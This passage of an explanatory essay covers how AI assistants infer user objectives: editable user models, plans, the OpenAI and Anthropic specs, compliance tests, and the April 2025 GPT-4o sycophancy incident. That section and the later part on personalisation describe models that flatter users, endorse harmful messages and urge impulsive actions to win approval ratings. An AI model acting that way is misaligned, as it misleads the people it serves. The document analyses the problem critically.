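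The lack of revisions has several possible explanations. Participants had only ten minutes with their chatbots, and both groups were largely satisfied with the result, so many may have seen nothing to fix. The chart could also reveal a real problem without showing which words to change. One person noticed that the chart gave little weight to honesty, even though the prompt explicitly asked for truthfulness, and then received false information from the chatbot.

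Both designs give ordinary users access to a model's internal workings, which is unusual. Huang, Yeh and colleagues reviewed such interfaces in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) and found that most serve expert auditors.

### Editable descriptions of the user

An editable description of the user could shape many tasks, not just one conversation. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that monitors a user's screen and notifications and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score. For example, while one of the researchers was writing the paper, the system inferred with a confidence of 0.5 that he was struggling with the technical evaluation. The system revises these statements as new evidence arrives and estimates how quickly each will go out of date, since "is a PhD student" should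 stay true for longer than "is debugging a memory leak".

These statements describe the person, whereas a just-in-time objective describes what the system should do for her. Lam and colleagues treat such statements as a possible starting point for objectives. For example, if a statement records that a writer has unresolved comments from her co-authors, the system could propose the objective of addressing them.

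Gumbo, an assistant built on the user model, suggests help without waiting for a request. It shows a suggestion if the expected benefit of interrupting is greater than that of staying silent, which reduces to

P > cost of a bad interruption / (benefit + cost of a bad interruption + cost of a missed suggestion)

where P is the probability that the user will find the suggestion valuable. If the benefit is 6, a bad interruption costs 3 and a missed suggestion costs 1, Gumbo should interrupt when P is above 0.3. A language model estimates all four numbers from the statements about the user, so one false statement can produce a bad suggestion and also make it look worth showing.

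This makes it important that users can correct statements. Gumbo has a memory page where they can view, edit, delete or add statements, and they can also rate its suggestions. A separate filter tries to block private information, such as a banking password, before it enters the user model. Gumbo has access to far more of a person's life than a single screenshot would show, so a mistake by the filter could expose more.

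In a test with 18 people's email, participants rated the statements as 76% accurate on average, and the statements with the highest confidence as 100% accurate. Separately, five people used Gumbo for five days, and two asked to keep it. These results support the system's inferences and suggestions, but they don't measure whether people corrected the statements. A wrong statement may also be easier to overlook than a wrong objective, because its effects can appear days later in an unrelated task.

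### Plans that people edit before an agent acts

Checking an objective matters more when a system can act, because a mistake may be hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that writes a plan in plain language and lets the user edit it before it acts. The user can add what she knows about how to do the task, and may be better at planning it than the agent. The final plan also shows her how many steps are complete.

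*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar plan inside a shared document for scientific research. The researcher and the agent can both work on the plan and carry out its steps, alternating between planning and doing. This suits goals that change during the work, because the result of one step may lead the researcher to change the next.

People can spot different mistakes in an agent's plan than in its objective. An agent with the objective "Improve this draft" might plan to check the grammar, reorganise the sections and rewrite the introduction. A writer who only wants her grammar fixed could miss the problem in the objective but would probably notice it in the plan, where she could delete the other two steps. However, a plan takes longer to read, and every step can look reasonable even when the goal is wrong.

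People do sometimes respond to a plan they are shown. In Baumann and colleagues' records of coding sessions, programmers sometimes interrupted the agent just after it had presented its plan. They were doing their own work, with no researcher to point out that they could intervene. But an interruption isn't necessarily an edit to the plan. People may also check a coding agent's plan more carefully than the objective behind a few comments on an essay, because coding agents can make serious mistakes.

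### When it is worth correcting an objective

A control for editing objectives may be working even if users make few edits. Correcting an objective, like answering a clarifying question, only makes sense if the reply improves enough to justify the reading, clicking and waiting. People who confirm good objectives quickly and change bad ones are using the control well.

Missing edits are worrying when people know an objective is wrong but leave it, or don't notice that it is wrong. Some students wanted a different tool but didn't ask for one, so people don't always leave an objective unedited because they are satisfied with it. Slow and complicated controls are a likely cause. That would fit with people's use of the slider, which takes one movement and affects the next reply, but the tasks and instructions differed too much between the two studies to be sure.

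Researchers could test this by showing people a wrong objective in a random share of sessions and varying how long a correction takes, from a few seconds to three minutes. If people fixed more errors when corrections were faster, speeding up the system would solve much of the problem. If they accepted wrong objectives even when corrections were almost instant, showing people the objective would protect them less than designers hope.

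## Deployed products: how developers set, state and correct the default

Poppins and similar prototypes infer an objective for one person's current task. A commercial assistant serves hundreds of millions of people, and its developer decides in advance what it should do when they leave something unspecified. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its assistant, Claude. When Chan reviewed the practice for the research organisation GovAI in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, no other developer had published a comparable document.

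### Who can change a default

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Some defaults give way more easily than others. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) assigns each rule one of five levels of authority. An operator, in the table below, is a company that builds its own product on the model. (OpenAI calls it a developer.)

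| Level of the rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through its own messages to the model |
| Developer | Operators, by explicit instruction |
| User | Users or operators, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Users or operators, explicitly or by implication |

Tone and style are guidelines, so a request can override them implicitly. If someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear even if nobody mentioned swearing. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so the model should depart from it only when someone explicitly asks, for example by requesting a one-sided speech.

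Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly lets operators change or restrict Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's policies and decide how far users may adjust it. For example, a journal could build Claude into its submission site and limit it to comments on grammar. A writer who wanted Claude to test her argument would then be restricted by the journal's default, and she might not be able to see the instruction that set it.

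Developers also revise defaults for everyone at once. In May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI also revises its written rules, the Model Spec. The main revisions in August 2026 concerned teenagers, false premises and models' limits, according to the same notes, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update for 29 October.

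### What the model should do when a request is unclear

OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. If the user's intent is still unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions "as appropriate". When it can take actions, such as deleting files, it should be more cautious and avoid mistakes that are hard to undo.

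For "Give feedback on this draft", this probably means the generic mixture of advice followed by a sentence such as "I've assumed you want general comments, so tell me if you only need a proofread." The mixture is robust because all three writers can tolerate it. The assumption about average people doesn't help much here, since the writers fall into three equal groups and none is typical. The added sentence helps by telling each writer that she can ask for something else. If she does, the model may still lean on its first answer, as Laban and colleagues found.

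Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and standards the user wouldn't think to mention. For example, someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so editing the content would interpret the request too liberally. Anthropic also asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and ask when there is "genuine ambiguity".

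If the three kinds of feedback are equally likely, the ambiguity seems genuine and Claude should ask. If the draft is full of grammatical errors but otherwise polished, a proofread may be plausible enough for Claude to start there. Anthropic also wants Claude to point out other bugs when it fixes one, but not necessarily to fix them. Similarly, if a writer asks only for typos, Claude could mention that her third section repeats the second and leave the section alone. She could then decide whether to change her goal.

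The two companies' instructions may lead to similar behaviour in practice, because "as appropriate" and "genuine" both leave the model to judge when to ask. Neither phrase defines how likely a wrong guess must be to justify a question, or how much inconvenience to the user is acceptable. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, the rule about stating assumptions and asking questions was only a guideline, according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A hint that the user was in a hurry could therefore be enough to override it.

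OpenAI also has a rule for instructions that change. A later message replaces an earlier one from the same person if it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. When the model can't tell a follow-up from a change of subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. If a writer asks for British spelling and "typos only", then asks for a shorter draft, the later request lifts the typos-only restriction, but the model should still use British spelling.

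This works well for revisions, where most details stay the same. It is riskier when the user switches tasks, because requirements from the old task can carry over into the new one. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process in full, the system drops part of it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant content, and the user may not know what was dropped. OpenAI lists tracking intent over time among the skills that written rules may never fully capture.

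### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule is evidence of what a developer intends, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and usually writes it up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. The models depart from it because training lags behind new rules, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, can't cover every situation, and doesn't always generalise as intended. Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training but warns that Claude may not live up to it.

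OpenAI has tested how far its models comply with its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations to cover 225 of its clauses. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short marking guide. A reply counted as compliant if the median of its five grades was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant replies |
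|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Scores rise sharply from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 models, partly because the older models are judged by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The two-point gap at the top is about 12 conversations. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, and language models may favour replies like their own. The researchers checked the marking guides against human judgements of sample replies, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

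These percentages can't show how reliably a model chooses between guessing and asking when a goal is unclear, because the test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average. Guo and Wolfe left tasks where the model acts on its own to other, internal tests, and they list longer conversations as a next step. They also warn against reading much into the absolute scores, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such requests occur.

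*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, also used language models as judges. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's principles 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's 79% of the time. The companies' rules differ, so the gap may reflect how hard the rules are to follow as much as how good the models are. The audit also predates Anthropic's current constitution, which Fortune (2026) reported as new in January 2026.

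Chan notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, covers destructive actions but doesn't clearly test whether the model pauses for clarification or approval when it should. The coding logs that Baumann and colleagues collected can't show this either, because nobody counted how many requests were ambiguous enough to need a question. Chan recommends that developers report a result for every behaviour in their documents or explain why there isn't one. He also warns that having to publish scores gives developers a reason to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones.

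### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic default version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and published two accounts of what went wrong. It had rolled out the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that it called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it endorsing harmful messages.

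By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI had been trying to make the default personality more intuitive, and it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second account, from 2 May, explains in more detail that OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

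An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main signal itself. Suppose training scores a reply by

w × main signal + (1 − w) × user approval

where w is the weight of the main signal. A frank reply to a draft gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.7. With w at 0.6, the frank reply wins by 0.68 to 0.58. With w at 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.64 to 0.59. The order reverses when w falls below 0.4, so a developer can cross that line through several small changes.

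OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings over the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

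OpenAI is describing its own mistake here, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The two posts don't compare the model with one trained without the thumbs ratings, so they don't show how much those ratings contributed. The account is still credible on the main point, because OpenAI admits that it had a warning and overruled it.

### Short-term approval and averaging

The update is good evidence that optimising for immediate approval can damage a default, but much weaker evidence about averaging. In the invented example, the flattering reply would still win even if every user had the same tastes. Training a separate model on each person's ratings wouldn't prevent this, since each model could learn to flatter its own user.

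In its first post, OpenAI notes that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". This is consistent with the theory of pooled preferences and is a good reason to give users more control, but OpenAI presents no evidence that disagreement between users caused the flattery.

Averaging may have helped hide the mistake. OpenAI judged the trial by aggregate measures, such as ratings and usage, which can look good even if a minority of users intensely disliked the new version, or liked it and were harmed. Because there was a single default, the mistake also reached ordinary users everywhere within two days.

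OpenAI could separate these explanations with data it probably has. If most users gave more thumbs-up to flattering replies than to frank ones, the cause would be a shared taste for flattery. If some users rewarded flattery and others punished it, pooling their ratings would matter more. OpenAI could also ask the same people to rate the same replies a week later to see whether their approval lasted. A writer preparing for a hostile seminar would give the most useful rating after it.

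### What users can change

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised users more control over the default. ChatGPT already had custom instructions, which apply across conversations, and OpenAI said it was building a way to choose among several default personalities. The Model Spec doesn't cover custom instructions or memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, because they are part of the product rather than the model. It does cover plans that the user confirms before a long task.

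| Control | What the user sees | What it could do for someone with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Standing instructions in her own words, often about style | Make the assistant ask which kind of feedback she wants |
| Personality preset | A style setting | Make the comments blunter or warmer, whatever their subject |
| Memory she can read and edit | A list of facts about her | Tell the assistant that she writes in a second language |
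| Plan before a long task | An objective, with steps and limits | Confirm that the assistant will correct grammar and change nothing else |

Normally, only a plan shows what the assistant is currently trying to achieve. A user can choose the right preset and still get blunt comments on her grammar when she wanted them on her argument. Correcting a false memory removes one source of bad guesses, but memory has the same limits as any other profile. Custom instructions could state an objective, but it would soon be out of date because the instructions apply to every conversation.

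OpenAI's fullest example of a plan is for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights and asks for corrections. OpenAI wants such agreements kept in a structured record, with fields for the maximum cost and the permitted tools. This record is close to the editable objectives that Lam and colleagues tested, but it also limits what the assistant may do. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants the model to behave, and some of the features in it may still be under development.

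Approval steps in current products can be narrower. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its product notes, the user checks the merchant, items, total and card before ChatGPT Wallet pays, then authorises the purchase with her face or fingerprint. This lets her stop a wrong purchase, but if the assistant looked for the cheapest coat when she wanted the warmest, the total and the merchant's name may not reveal the mistake.

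OpenAI also warns in the Model Spec that asking people to approve trivial actions could train them to approve everything. Some users of Poppins showed a similar habit. For a small task, one question about the most important assumption could therefore protect users better than a long plan.

The effect of these controls depends on how many people use them. In its two posts on GPT-4o, OpenAI doesn't report what share of users had written custom instructions. That figure would show how many people still depend on the default, though not how many are satisfied with it.

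### When adapting to the user becomes flattery

Personalisation might help where a default fits nobody well, but *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, by Tolety, Mika and colleagues, argues that the usual methods will "almost inevitably" produce sycophancy. The paper reasons that people tend to approve of replies that are simple, reassuring or in line with what they already believe, so a system that learns each person's tastes from ratings and continued use will learn what that person likes to hear. Companies have a commercial reason to keep personalising this way, because an assistant that knows its user well is harder to leave.

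Suppose an assistant learns that a writer gives a thumbs-up whenever it praises her work. She then uploads a draft for a seminar where she expects hostile questions, and asks whether the argument holds. A personalised reply might call it persuasive and suggest two small edits. That reply would fit her past ratings without properly testing the argument, and she might not find out until the seminar.

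"Almost inevitably" is a strong claim, and Tolety and colleagues support it mainly with argument and earlier research in a position paper. The GPT-4o update supports the part about ratings, though it involved a default shared by all users. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. The risk also depends on what the assistant remembers. It is more likely to flatter a user if it has recorded that she reacts badly to criticism than if it has recorded that she prefers short replies.

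Tolety and colleagues suggest that when a question has a verifiable answer, personalisation should change only the style, so two people who ask whether a proof is valid should get the same verdict in different words. Subjective questions are harder because they may have no correct answer. The researchers ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is then sycophantic at all, or whether a model should always stay neutral. Feedback on a draft falls between these cases. Whether the third section repeats the second is close to a matter of fact, but whether the tone is too formal depends on the writer and her readers.

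Some developers draw a similar line in their rules. OpenAI promises that in its own products, customisation and personalisation will never override a principle above the guideline level. In the earlier version of the Model Spec that thezvi describes, the rule against sycophancy was one level higher, at user level. Together, these rules mean that a remembered preference could make the assistant gentler but shouldn't make it call a weak argument strong. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid flattery and to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Both safeguards depend on models following the rules, and the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update.

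OpenAI also plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate ratings. This should help when users tire of flattery or see its consequences. It would help less with a writer who never learns that her argument was weak, because she could stay satisfied for years.

A developer could test memory directly by submitting the same draft with the same request many times and changing only what the assistant remembers about the writer. Across runs, it would remember that she is proud of her argument, that she doubts it, or that she likes short replies. Changes in length or warmth would be ordinary personalisation. If the assistant found fewer flaws when it remembered that she was proud, memory would be producing flattery, and the developer could measure how much.
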